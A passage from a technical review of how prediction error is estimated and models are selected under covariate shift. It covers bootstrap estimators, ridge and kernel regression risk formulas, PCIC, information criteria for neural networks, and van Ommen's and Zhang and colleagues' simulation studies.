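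| Logistic, 50 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The sign of the first entry looks reversed, because cross-validation should be too low under this shift. Its size is also puzzling, because Xu and Tibshirani's own formula implies that cross-validation falls only 35 to 40% short for a correct model. The ranking of the methods is still believable, since the bootstrap estimates allow for the extra estimation error in the target and cross-validation doesn't.

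The absolute errors improved much less than the signed ones. All the input means move by 2 in the same direction, so the target error depends heavily on the error in the sum of the coefficients, which varies from one training sample to the next. An unbiased estimate of the average error can't follow that variation.

The logistic simulations also subsampled the source so that one class was three times as common as the other. Selecting cases by class changes the distribution of y given x in the source, so this was not pure covariate shift. That may be one reason the bootstrap estimates remained noticeably biased there.

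When Xu and Tibshirani made the output depend on the squares of some inputs and also shifted the inputs, none of the estimates resembled the true error. They call this misspecification artificial and drastic, and say it is unreasonable to expect good performance under it. But milder misspecification causes the same problem, because the bootstrap simulates outputs from the fitted model, which is therefore always correct within the simulation. For the straight line fitted to the slight curve 0.1x², the bootstrap estimate averages 1.08, like XAIC's, while the true target error is 1.41.

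Their real data were yearly violent crime rates in US states from 1977 to 2014, with 42 demographic predictors and 1,887 records. They fitted a lasso to one part of the data, estimated what its error would be on the rest, and compared that estimate with the actual error. They split the data in three ways: by record at random, by state at random, and by clustering the states into two dissimilar groups. The table gives the mean squared difference between estimated and actual error over 200 splits.

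| How the data were divided | Cross-validation | Second estimator, multiplied | Second estimator, relaxed lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0060 |
| Random states | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Two clusters of states | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

In the hardest case, the better version of the bootstrap lowered the root mean squared difference from 0.95 to 0.75, but most of the error remained. Xu and Tibshirani acknowledge that the relation between demographics and crime probably differs between states. The simulation also gives every record independent noise, although successive years in one state are surely correlated. In another test, they trained on six western and southwestern states and predicted each of the others in turn. The bootstrap estimates were more accurate than cross-validation for every state.

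### As many parameters as observations

When p is a sizeable fraction of n, the curvature of the training loss no longer converges to I_S, and the classical formula understates the estimation error. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) derive a formula to replace it in ridge regression when n and p grow in proportion. Ridge regression minimizes the average squared error plus ρ‖θ‖², where ρ is the penalty level.

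Let the inputs have mean zero and covariance C_S in the source and C_T in the target. The first step is to find an effective penalty μ, which solves

μ = ρ + (μ/n) tr[C_S (C_S + μI)⁻¹].

The second is to calculate

v = tr[C_T C_S (C_S + μI)⁻²] / (n − tr[C_S² (C_S + μI)⁻²]).

If only the inputs shift and the best linear coefficients stay at θ₀, the squared error in the target approaches

σ² + σ²v + μ² θ₀ᵀ (C_S + μI)⁻¹ (C_T + vC_S) (C_S + μI)⁻¹ θ₀.

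The three terms are noise, variance and squared bias. With no penalty and fewer inputs than observations, μ is zero, the bias vanishes and v becomes tr(C_T C_S⁻¹)/(n − p). This is the same trace term as in the classical formula, divided by n − p instead of n. In the earlier example with 20 inputs, 100 observations and doubled standard deviations in the target, it gives an excess error of 80/80 = 1.00. The classical formula gives 0.80, and the exact value is 1.01.

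With more inputs than observations, μ is positive even without a penalty. Many sets of coefficients then fit the training data perfectly. As ρ goes to zero, ridge regression converges to the set with the smallest sum of squares, so it still shrinks the coefficients. For 150 uncorrelated inputs with variance 1 and 100 observations, μ is 0.5, and each fitted coefficient is on average 1/(1 + μ), or two thirds, of its true value.

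A negative penalty can undo some of this shrinkage, but it also increases the variance. Suppose that in this example θ₀ has length 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the target variance is 10 in the direction of θ₀ but averages 1 over all directions. Without a penalty, the excess squared error in the target is 1.35. The best penalty is about −0.04, which lowers the excess to 1.01. For predictions on the source, the best penalty would be +0.015. The formula fails for penalties below about −0.05, where the variance becomes infinite. In this set-up, the best penalty is negative whenever the target variance in the direction of θ₀ exceeds 1.27.

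Patil and colleagues prove that covariate shift alone never makes a negative penalty optimal when there are fewer inputs than observations. They also show that if the true coefficient vector θ₀ points in a random direction, the penalty with the lowest expected risk is (p/n)σ²/α² for every target, where α² is the expected squared length of θ₀. In that case, tuning the penalty on the source still selects the right value, but the resulting error estimate applies only to the source.

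One experiment tested ridge regression on MNIST handwritten digits, removing more and more digits from the target. The best penalty fell from 1.03 with all digits present to 0.48, 0.00 and −0.48, and finally to what must be −1.44. (The table omits the last minus sign, but its caption says the penalty becomes more negative.) Removing digits also changes the mix of outputs, so the experiment illustrates distribution shift in general more than covariate shift.

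Adding source data never increases the limiting target risk if one chooses the best penalty for the target each time, even when the relation between inputs and output changes. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Nguyen and colleagues that more data can hurt, because they tuned the shrinkage to the source rather than the target.

The formula describes target risk but cannot be computed from data, because its bias term contains the unknown θ₀. Patil and colleagues leave data-driven tuning to future work. The version above also requires the best linear coefficients to be the same in source and target, which is usually false if the true relation is curved.

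Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, give a similar formula for kernel regression, which is ridge regression on a possibly infinite set of features of the inputs. They derive it with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous but has a good record. They scale the features φⱼ so that, over the source, each has a mean square of 1 and the average product of any two is zero. The overlap matrix then contains the same averages over the target,

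Oⱼₖ = E_T[φⱼ(x) φₖ(x)].

For a finite set of features, the trace of the matrix is the trace term. The full matrix also determines how the shift affects the bias, and the shift can raise or lower the total error.

Canatar and colleagues took 1,000 images of the digits 8 and 9 and used their formula to search for weightings of the test images that would minimise or maximise the error. They then trained neural networks with 2,000 units in each hidden layer, and the networks' errors closely followed the predictions for both weightings. The formula applies to very wide networks because they behave like kernel regression. But it requires the true function, which the researchers obtained from the labels of all the images, so it is more useful for explaining target error than for predicting it on unlabelled data.

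### Singular models and posterior variance

Consider a network with a single hidden unit, whose prediction is

θ₁ · max(0, θ₂ + θ₃x) + θ₄.

If the true relation is flat, setting θ₁ to zero reproduces it, and θ₂ and θ₃ can then take any values. The log loss has no curvature in those directions, so the Fisher information has no inverse. A ridge penalty would make the matrix invertible, but the second-order expansion would still approximate the loss poorly, because the best parameter values form a surface instead of a point.

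The posterior covariance information criterion (PCIC) of Iba and Yano avoids the inverse by using a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over parameter values given the data. They weight the data as Shimodaira does, so the posterior density is proportional to

π(θ) · Πᵢ f(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)^(r(xᵢ)^λ),

where π is the prior density. Predictions average f over this posterior. With E_post and Var_post for the posterior mean and variance, the criterion is

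PCIC = −(1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ) log E_post[f(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)] + (1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ)^(1+λ) Var_post[log f(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)].

The first term is the ratio-weighted training loss of the Bayesian prediction, and the second is the penalty. If r is 1 everywhere, PCIC becomes the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which Watanabe developed for singular models without covariate shift. In PCIC's general form, the penalty is a posterior covariance between the function that determines the fit and the log density used to evaluate it. Under covariate shift, the two differ only by the factor r^λ, so the penalty needs only a posterior variance.

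For a regular model in large samples, the posterior variance of log f can replace the matrix inverse because it leads to the same optimism. The posterior is close to a normal distribution with covariance H_w⁻¹/n, where H_w is the curvature of the weighted loss. Near the centre of the posterior, log f for observation i is roughly linear in θ with gradient sᵢ, so its variance is about sᵢᵀH_w⁻¹sᵢ/n. Multiplying this by r^(1+λ) and averaging over the observations gives tr(J_w H_w⁻¹)/n, the optimism in Shimodaira's criterion. The posterior of a singular model isn't normal, but the variance of log f still exists and can be calculated.

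In practice, one draws parameter values from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, calculates log f for every observation at every draw, and takes each observation's variance across the draws. This needs only one run, whereas cross-validation would need many. Iba and Yano (2022) extend the method to other losses in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Arbitrary Loss Functions*, and point out that inverting the curvature matrix takes on the order of p³ operations and is often numerically unstable.

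The 2022 paper also connects the penalty to leave-one-out cross-validation. Slightly reducing an observation's weight changes the posterior mean of its loss at a rate equal to a posterior covariance. Extrapolating linearly from this rate to zero weight gives a first-order approximation to leaving the observation out. This is the Bayesian counterpart of the infinitesimal jackknife.

Iba and Yano prove that the average of PCIC differs from the average target risk of the Bayesian prediction by less than order 1/n, for both regular and singular models. They assume that the density ratio is known, that the weights stay between two positive constants, and that the parameter values that are best for the weighted fit are also best for the target. This last condition usually fails when the model is wrong and λ is below 1, as it did for the flat line and the sloping one in the curved example, although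 Iba and Yano say that weights that don't depend on θ satisfy it. Shimodaira's theorem covers this case for regular models, but neither result applies to a misspecified singular model with partial weighting.

Both of Iba and Yano's regression experiments involve misspecified models. The true relation was the same noisy curve as in Sugiyama and colleagues' regression experiment. Iba and Yano drew 50 source inputs from a standard normal distribution and 50 target inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. This shift is mild, since the density ratio never exceeds 3.9 and the 50 source observations have an effective sample size of about 18 under the target distribution.

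The first experiment fitted a straight line, for which the posterior can be calculated exactly, using values of λ from 0.01 to 2. PCIC stayed close to the actual target loss over this range, while WAIC, calculated from the unweighted likelihood, did not follow the change in λ.

The second experiment used the network with one hidden unit and compared λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. The simulated posterior was clearly not normal. On average, the λ selected by PCIC gave a target loss very close to the lowest available, and closer than the λ selected by WAIC did. The results support the theory and suggest that PCIC may work beyond the stated conditions. But WAIC is a weak baseline here, because it is not designed to estimate target risk. A comparison with importance-weighted cross-validation would have been more informative.

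Strong priors bring back the problem of shrinkage. The 2022 paper shows that, when estimating a mean, the penalty is accurate unless the prior is about as informative as the data. For example, suppose the prior is exactly as informative as the data and the true mean lies two noise standard deviations from the prior's centre. The penalty from the paper's posterior covariance formula is then about twice the true gap between training and new data. The paper corrects this by dividing the log prior into n equal parts and adding one part to each observation's contribution to the fit before calculating the covariance.

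### Information criteria for neural networks

The curvature matrix of a network with a million parameters has 10¹² entries, so nobody can invert it directly. A common shortcut for Takeuchi's criterion keeps only the diagonals of its two matrices:

tr(K_S I_S⁻¹) ≈ Σⱼ (K_S)ⱼⱼ / ((I_S)ⱼⱼ + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In directions where the loss is almost flat, which are common in large networks, the value of ε can largely determine the result.

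The diagonal version ignores every interaction between parameters. Without covariate shift this can be harmless, because for a correct model each ratio is 1 and the sum is still p. Under covariate shift the error is more serious. In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.99 in the source and 0 in the target, the trace term is 100.5, but a diagonal approximation gives 2 because I_T and I_S have identical diagonals.

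Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested the penalties of AIC, TIC and WAIC on image classifiers. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed for each kind, and also varied depth and width for one of them, Network in Network (NiN). They then measured accuracy on ordinary test images, on images with corruptions such as noise, and on sequences of slightly perturbed images.

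The AIC penalty was twice the number of parameters, and the TIC penalty was the diagonal approximation. The WAIC penalty was the variance of the log-likelihood across random versions of the network, produced with dropout or by adding noise to the weights. All three penalties were computed from source data alone, so the benchmark tests whether the ordinary penalties can indicate which networks will lose the most accuracy between the training images and the shifted ones. It doesn't test a corrected criterion, which would also use the target inputs.

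Nakai and colleagues compared networks that differed in only one setting and checked whether the one with the larger penalty also had the larger gap. A score of 1 means that it always did, −1 that it always had the smaller gap, and 0 that the penalty doesn't help predict which gap is larger. The table gives average scores over the three kinds of network, with two other measures for comparison. Sharpness is how much the loss rises after a small change in the parameters, and the input gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the image.

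| Measure | Gap on ordinary images | Gap on corrupted images | Gap on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC penalty | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| TIC penalty, diagonal | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| WAIC penalty | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Sharpness | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Input gradient | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The AIC penalty was no help in ranking the networks. It is the same for any two networks of the same size, so it can't rank networks that differ only in how they were trained. Where size did vary, larger networks tended to have smaller gaps on the shifted images, the opposite of what the penalty implies. The TIC and WAIC penalties did better on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but their scores were still low. A score of 0.16 means that about 58% of pairs are in the right order. Most of that 0.16 came from NiN, where the TIC penalty scored 0.33 on corrupted images, compared with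 an average of about 0.07 for the other two kinds of network.

Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets. They scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the network with the smallest gap on shifted images and 1 for the one with the largest. The three information criteria averaged 0.24, compared with 0.39 for a random choice. Accuracy on ordinary validation images averaged 0.18, and the best measure, a version of sharpness, averaged 0.13. These figures cover only networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly, a restriction they had not specified in advance. A small gap also does not imply a low target risk, because a network with poor accuracy on both kinds of image can have a small gap.

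A full version of Takeuchi's criterion might have ranked the networks better than the approximation did, but its penalty would still measure how much the training loss understates the loss on new source images. The theory gives no reason to expect this to predict accuracy on corrupted images. Replacing the source curvature with the target curvature would fix that in principle, but the result would still depend on the model being correct for corrupted images, and a network trained only on clean photographs may well not be.

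The parametric bootstrap needs no curvature matrix, so it can be applied directly to neural networks. Xu and Tibshirani tried it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and 10,000 heavily corrupted test images. Its estimates correlated with the actual error rates about as well as those of two methods designed for classifiers. One uses the network's average confidence, and the other uses how far the network's parameters move when it is retrained on its own predictions for the target images. Unlike the bootstrap, both methods need calibration before they give an error rate. The bootstrap is slower because every simulated data set requires another 500 training steps.

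A second version of the test replaced the labels of both the training images and the corrupted ones to ensure that only the inputs shifted. One ResNet18 network generated the new labels by sampling from its predicted probabilities, and another was trained on the relabelled training images. The bootstrap again did about as well as the other two methods. But because the labels came from a network of the same design as the one under test, the assumption of a correct model is far more plausible here than it would be for real labels.

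## Do the corrected criteria choose better models?

People often use AIC and cross-validation to choose between models rather than to measure the risk of one. Only the differences between the candidates' estimates matter for that choice. If those differences are noisy, a criterion can select a poor model even though it is unbiased for every candidate. An error that is the same for all candidates doesn't affect the choice. Arlot's French survey *Cross-validation* (2017) illustrates this with a toy example that adds a single random number, with mean 1 and variance 1, to all the estimates. They become biased and much noisier, but the candidate with the lowest estimate stays the same.

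### Noise that cancels and noise that doesn't

Ordinary cross-validation behaves much like the toy example. *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (Wager, 2019) splits the cross-validated squared error into three parts: the average squared noise in the outputs, the model's excess error, and a cross term between the noise and the model's error. The squared noise is the same for every model, and it causes most of the estimate's variation for flexible methods whose excess error shrinks more slowly than 1/n. For these methods, the estimate contains almost no information about a particular model's risk. But when two of them are compared, the shared noise cancels and the cross term shrinks faster than the excess error, so the probability that cross-validation picks the more accurate one approaches 1 as n grows.

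Wager illustrates this with boosted trees and a random forest, fitted to 1,600 observations of ten inputs. The forest predicted noticeably better, but over 1,000 repetitions the two methods' cross-validation errors had almost the same distribution. The two errors rose and fell together from one data set to the next, and their difference consistently showed that the forest was better.

Cancellation helps less when one parametric candidate contains the other. Their excess errors are of order 1/n, the same order as the cross term. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) notes that the probability of choosing a slightly overfitting model then doesn't fall to zero as n grows. AIC has the same weakness. If the true relationship is a straight line and the noise variance is known, AIC adds an unnecessary x² term in 16% of samples, at any sample size.

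Under covariate shift, such mistakes can greatly increase prediction error. The table shows the excess squared error in the target for four ways of choosing between a line and a quadratic, calculated from the large-sample formulas. It uses the earlier example with 100 observations, source inputs centred on 0 and target inputs centred on 2.

| Rule | Truth is a line | Truth is the curve 0.1x² |
|---|---|---|
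| Always the line | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| AIC | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| XAIC | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Always the quadratic | 0.23 | 0.23 |

When the truth is a line, AIC includes x² in only 16% of samples, but this raises the target risk by more than half as much as always including it would, because those are the samples in which noise has made the coefficient large. XAIC's threshold of 18 prevents this mistake, but it also excludes x² when the truth is curved. Which criterion chooses better therefore depends on the unknown truth, even though only XAIC estimates the target risk of a correct model without bias.

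Importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV) has a different problem, because its noise only partly cancels when two models are compared. Suppose the two models are fixed predictions of the curve, the flat line at 0.1 and the line 0.4x − 0.3. With 100 observations, the weighted squared error of the flat line has a standard deviation of 4.9. The difference between the two weighted errors has a standard deviation of 3.4, while the true difference is only 0.32. The largest weights fall on inputs near 4, where the lines are far apart, so much of the noise there affects the two errors differently.

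A less accurate risk estimate can lead to better model selection. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) cites an experiment by Breiman and Spector in which leave-one-out estimated risk best, but ten-fold cross-validation selected models more accurately. The survey adds that some bias can compensate for a large variance, particularly when the signal is weak. For example, overestimating the risk of complex models makes it less likely that one of them is selected by chance.

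### Van Ommen's polynomial study

Van Ommen tested XAIC as a selection method in his 2014 paper. In the first study, each training set had 100 inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the noise had variance 0.1. The candidates were polynomials of degree 0 to 6, and the true function was either x + 2 or |x|. One version of XAIC assumed target inputs like those in the source, and another assumed normally distributed target inputs with variance 4.

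The table gives the average degree each criterion selected over 100 training sets. AIC, XAIC and FAIC include small-sample corrections. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with log n, which is 4.6 here.

| Criterion | Truth x + 2 | Truth is the absolute value of x |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.33 | 5.38 |
| BIC | 1.02 | 4.70 |
| XAIC, target like source | 1.10 | 3.57 |
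| XAIC, target variance 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| FAIC at x = 0 | 1.94 | 5.56 |
| FAIC at x = 4 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

XAIC for the wider target chose the same degree in all 100 runs of each problem because of its penalties. For the absolute value, going from a constant to a quadratic lowers −2 log L by about 116 on average and raises XAIC's penalty by about 27. Going on to a quartic lowers −2 log L by only another 20 or so. The two extra terms raise AIC's penalty by 4 and XAIC's by more than 800, so adding them lowers AIC but raises XAIC.

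According to van Ommen, both versions of XAIC had low squared errors overall. The wide-target version did better far from the centre and worse near it, where more complex polynomials fit the absolute value function more closely.

### A different model for each input

Focused AIC (FAIC) recalculates κ and chooses a model for each target input. Near the centre of the source data, κ is small and FAIC can choose complex models, while further out it tends to choose simple ones. The resulting prediction curve can jump where the chosen model changes, and it is harder to interpret than a single model.

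When the true function was x + 2, FAIC did worse than AIC near x = 0, but its squared error averaged over the source inputs was a twentieth of AIC's. AIC occasionally chose a high-degree model, which made large errors at outlying inputs and raised its average. When the true function was |x|, FAIC also did well compared with the other methods at every input tested, but a method can do so and still predict poorly. At x = 4, where the true value is 4, the best constant for the source predicts 0.8 and the best quadratic predicts 6.8.

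Van Ommen points out that FAIC, unlike XAIC, can have a higher variance than AIC because its penalty changes with the target input. With an intercept and six standard normal input variables, κ averages about 7 but has a standard deviation of 3.5 across target inputs.

FAIC also measures a model's misfit over all the training data but its estimation error only at the target point. Suppose an input has a coefficient of 0.1, the noise variance is 0.1 and n is 60. At a target point where this input equals 1, omitting it adds 0.01 to the expected squared error and including it adds about 0.0017. At a point where it equals 3, both amounts are nine times as large, so including it is still right. But the drop in −2 log L that FAIC requires to include it rises from 2 to 10, and the average drop is only 7. FAIC will therefore often omit this input where omitting it does the most harm.

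### Six inputs and small coefficients

Van Ommen's second study used all subsets of six inputs. The true function was

2 + u₁ + 0.1u₂ + 0.03u₃ + 0.001u₄ + 0.003u₅,

with noise variance 0.1 and a standard normal target. The training inputs came from the same normal distribution, from a uniform distribution, or from an equal mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution. The table gives the squared error above the noise, in thousandths, averaged over 50 repetitions.

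| Criterion | Normal, n = 60 | Uniform, n = 60 | Mixture, n = 60 | Normal, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| XAIC | 11.9 | 12.3 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| FAIC | 12.3 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 7.7 |
| BIC | 11.3 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 7.3 |

XAIC was never worse than AIC, but it had the lowest error outright only for uniform inputs. BIC did best with 60 normal inputs, and FAIC did best for the mixture, where some target inputs have far more training data nearby than others.

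The design favors BIC, which tends to select small models. With 60 observations, including an input adds about 0.1/60 = 0.0017 to the squared error, so it improves predictions only if its coefficient exceeds 0.04, which is true only of u₁ and u₂. A model with just those two inputs would have an excess error of about 0.006, roughly half that of the models selected by each criterion.

These results provide little evidence about large shifts. All three training distributions have the same mean and covariance as the target, so XAIC agrees with AIC in large samples. The study therefore tests the finite-sample part of the correction. The differences are also small relative to the noise. Moving from AIC to XAIC lowers the total squared error for normal inputs from 0.1125 to 0.1119, and van Ommen gives no standard errors.

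Averaging the models helped more than changing the criterion. The averages used Akaike weights, which are proportional to exp(−criterion/2). With 60 normal inputs, averaging lowered AIC's excess from 12.5 to 10.1 thousandths and XAIC's from 11.9 to 9.9.

### Estimating the misfit of smaller models

Neither XAIC nor FAIC accounts for the extra misfit that a model with too few inputs may have in the target. *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation* (Kawakubo, Sugasawa and Kubokawa, 2015) estimates this misfit for linear mixed models, which combine a regression with a random effect for each group. In small-area estimation, the groups are places with only a few sampled units each, and the aim is to predict the average over all units in a place. The inputs of the unsampled units are known individually or as an average. Conditional AIC, which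 Vaida and Blanchard introduced in 2005, measures how well a model predicts for these same places rather than for new ones.

Kawakubo and colleagues assume that a model with all the candidate inputs is correct and use it to estimate the misfit of smaller models. In a regression without group effects, the main correction is

(sum of the squared misfits at the target inputs) / (noise variance + average misfit in the source).

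For the line fitted to the curve 0.1x², this is 0.34/1.02 = 0.33 per target observation. With 100 target observations it is 33, compared with XAIC's whole penalty of 8.

The estimated criterion has a bias of order 1/n, whether a candidate model contains the true model or omits part of it. A parametric bootstrap reduces the bias to order 1/n² for candidates that contain the true model. In a simulation, the true model used five of seven inputs, and each of ten areas had three sampled and three unsampled units. The table compares the true criterion with the average estimates from two methods. The first is unbiased for candidates that contain the true model. The second also estimates the misfit, without the bootstrap.

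| Inputs in the model | True value | Assuming a correct model | Estimating the misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206.4 | 137.4 | 205.7 |
| 3 | 140.8 | 114.7 | 140.5 |
| 4 | 132.6 | 117.4 | 133.0 |
| 5 (true model) | 116.5 | 116.5 | 118.4 |
| 7 | 128.9 | 128.9 | 129.0 |

The method that assumes a correct model estimated prediction risk almost exactly for models with five or more inputs, but on average it ranked the model with three inputs ahead of the true model. The sampled and unsampled inputs came from the same distribution, so chance differences between small samples were enough to cause this. With 15 or 20 areas, the errors were smaller and often had the opposite sign.

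The estimates are still noisy after this bias is removed. In the choice between a line and a quadratic, let ĉ be the estimated coefficient of the quadratic term, with the term scaled to have variance 1 in the source. The unbiased estimate of the risk added by omitting the term is 17(ĉ² − 1/n), while including it adds 17/n. The factor 17 cancels, so the rule is to include the term if nĉ² exceeds 2, which is AIC's rule. When only one term is in question, the shift multiplies both risks by the same factor and so doesn't affect which model is better. The target inputs do affect the choice when there are several terms, because the factor differs from term to term.

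Kawakubo and colleagues also used land prices around 47 stations on a railway line near Tokyo. They drew repeated samples of 189 plots from a synthetic population based on the real data. When their criterion used each unsampled plot's inputs, the predictions were about as accurate as with ordinary conditional AIC. When it used only the average inputs around each station, the errors were smaller than with ordinary conditional AIC in most areas. They say the theoretical reason isn't clear. On the original data, the version using averages chose three inputs and ordinary conditional AIC chose five.

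### Choosing or averaging the weighting exponent

Choosing the exponent λ is also model selection, since each value gives a different candidate. Shimodaira's criterion and IWCV can both be used to choose it, but neither can correct for a poor estimate of the density ratio r. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) warns that all powers of a poor estimate are unreliable too, and proposes estimating a bounded relative ratio directly for each amount of weighting.

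Zhang and colleagues average the fits instead of selecting one. They fit a linear model by weighted least squares for each exponent on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, …, 1, and combine the coefficients with nonnegative weights w that add up to 1. The weights minimize

C(w) = [θ̂(w) − θ̂₁]ᵀ M_T [θ̂(w) − θ̂₁] + φσ̂² tr(M_T L(w) L₁ᵀ).

Here θ̂(w) is the combined fit, θ̂₁ is the fully weighted fit, and M_T is the average of xxᵀ over the target inputs. The matrices L(w) and L₁ map the training outputs to the coefficients θ̂(w) and θ̂₁. The first term measures the distance from the fully weighted fit, and the second penalizes shared noise. Minimizing the first term alone would always give θ̂₁. The earlier unbiasedness result is for φ = 2, but Zhang and colleagues also use φ = log n.

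Their main theorem shows that, for misspecified models, the ratio of the averaged fit's excess error to that of the best possible combination approaches 1. The theorem requires a bounded density ratio, errors in the estimated ratio that are small compared with the remaining misfit, and a misfit that doesn't vanish too quickly. Under these conditions, full weighting alone also achieves this limit, because its misfit is already the lowest any linear fit can have and its estimation error becomes negligible by comparison. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer averaging to full weighting, and any advantage has to appear in finite samples.

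If the model is correct and φ grows with n, the weights concentrate on exponents near zero, and therefore on the ordinary fit. The proof doesn't cover a fixed φ such as 2, because both terms of the criterion are then of order 1/n and noise can keep moving the weights, much as AIC keeps adding unnecessary terms. In simulations with φ = log n, the average weight on the ordinary fit rose towards 1 as the sample size increased from 25 to 1,600, but more slowly when the shift was larger.

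In the main simulation under misspecification, a linear model with six inputs omitted two cubic terms and an interaction. The source had 50 to 200 observations. Each input had a standard deviation of 1.5 in the source and 1 in the target, and the means of two inputs shifted by 1.2 or 1.5. With the larger shift, 100 observations give an effective sample size of only about 9 for estimating seven coefficients. The ordinary fit was particularly competitive when the sample was small and the noise large, and stronger weighting became more useful as the noise fell. Averaging with φ = log n was competitive throughout.

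In the real-data test, Zhang and colleagues predicted birth weight from US birth records, with 2016 as the source and 2024 as the target. The linear model had 28 coefficients. For each of 1,000 repetitions, they subtracted the best method's squared error in the target from each method's. The table gives the average differences in thousandths of a square kilogram.

| Method | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 150 | n = 200 |
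|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, φ = log n | 10.3 | 2.17 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Averaging, φ = 2 | 10.7 | 2.37 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Exponent chosen by IWCV | 11.0 | 2.34 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Exponent chosen by Shimodaira's criterion | 12.7 | 2.77 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| No weighting | 11.2 | 2.61 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| Full weighting | 14.2 | 3.49 | 1.83 | 0.99 |

Averaging with φ = log n did best at every sample size. IWCV always beat the unweighted fit, but Shimodaira's criterion did so only at n = 200, probably because it corrects weakly at high leverage. With 28 coefficients and 50 observations, the average leverage is 0.56. At that leverage, the criterion multiplies a squared residual by 2.1, while exact leave-one-out multiplies it by 5.2. Combining the fits with weights based on Shimodaira's criterion, as in van Ommen's study, lowered the criterion's figure at every sample size, such as from 2.77 to 2.52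 at n = 100.

The gains are small in absolute terms. At n = 100, averaging lowered the squared error by 0.00044 compared with no weighting. If a typical prediction is off by 400 grams, the squared error is 0.16, so the improvement is about 0.3%.

### From small simulations to practice

Averaging models did better than selecting one with the same criterion in both sets of comparisons that tested it, and this is the most useful lesson for similar problems. The rankings of individual criteria are harder to generalize because they depend on conditions that each simulation fixes in advance. BIC does better when most coefficients are close to zero, XAIC when a simple model is nearly correct, and weighting when the noise is low enough for misfit to matter. Most of the designs also have few inputs and a target that lies largely within the source, and in all of them the relation between inputs and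 output stays the same from source to target.

Results from deep learning are less favourable to IWCV. *IW-GAE* (2023) compared ways to choose training checkpoints and settings for classifiers adapted to an unlabelled target. Its own importance-weighted method chose better than IWCV and a lower-variance variant of IWCV. So did all but one of the methods that use only the model's predictions on target inputs, for instance how confident they are. A confidence score doesn't estimate risk, so this is another case in which a criterion can rank models well without measuring their error. The results also suggest that the advantage of IWCV in small regressions may not carry over to images, where the density ratio is much harder to estimate.

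The way researchers choose settings can matter more than the method they are testing. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which carefully tuned ordinary training matched most specialised algorithms when all used the same selection procedure. According to *SKADA-Bench* (2024), few papers on adaptation validate their settings without target labels. Comparisons that use target labels for tuning don't show how well the same method will do without them.

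Users can run a more relevant test on their own problem, because they have the inputs from both populations. They can simulate outputs under several plausible relations between inputs and outputs and several noise levels, apply each criterion to the simulated source data, and compare the chosen models on the simulated target data. This shows whether the choice of criterion matters at their sample size, and under which assumptions, though it doesn't show which relation is true.
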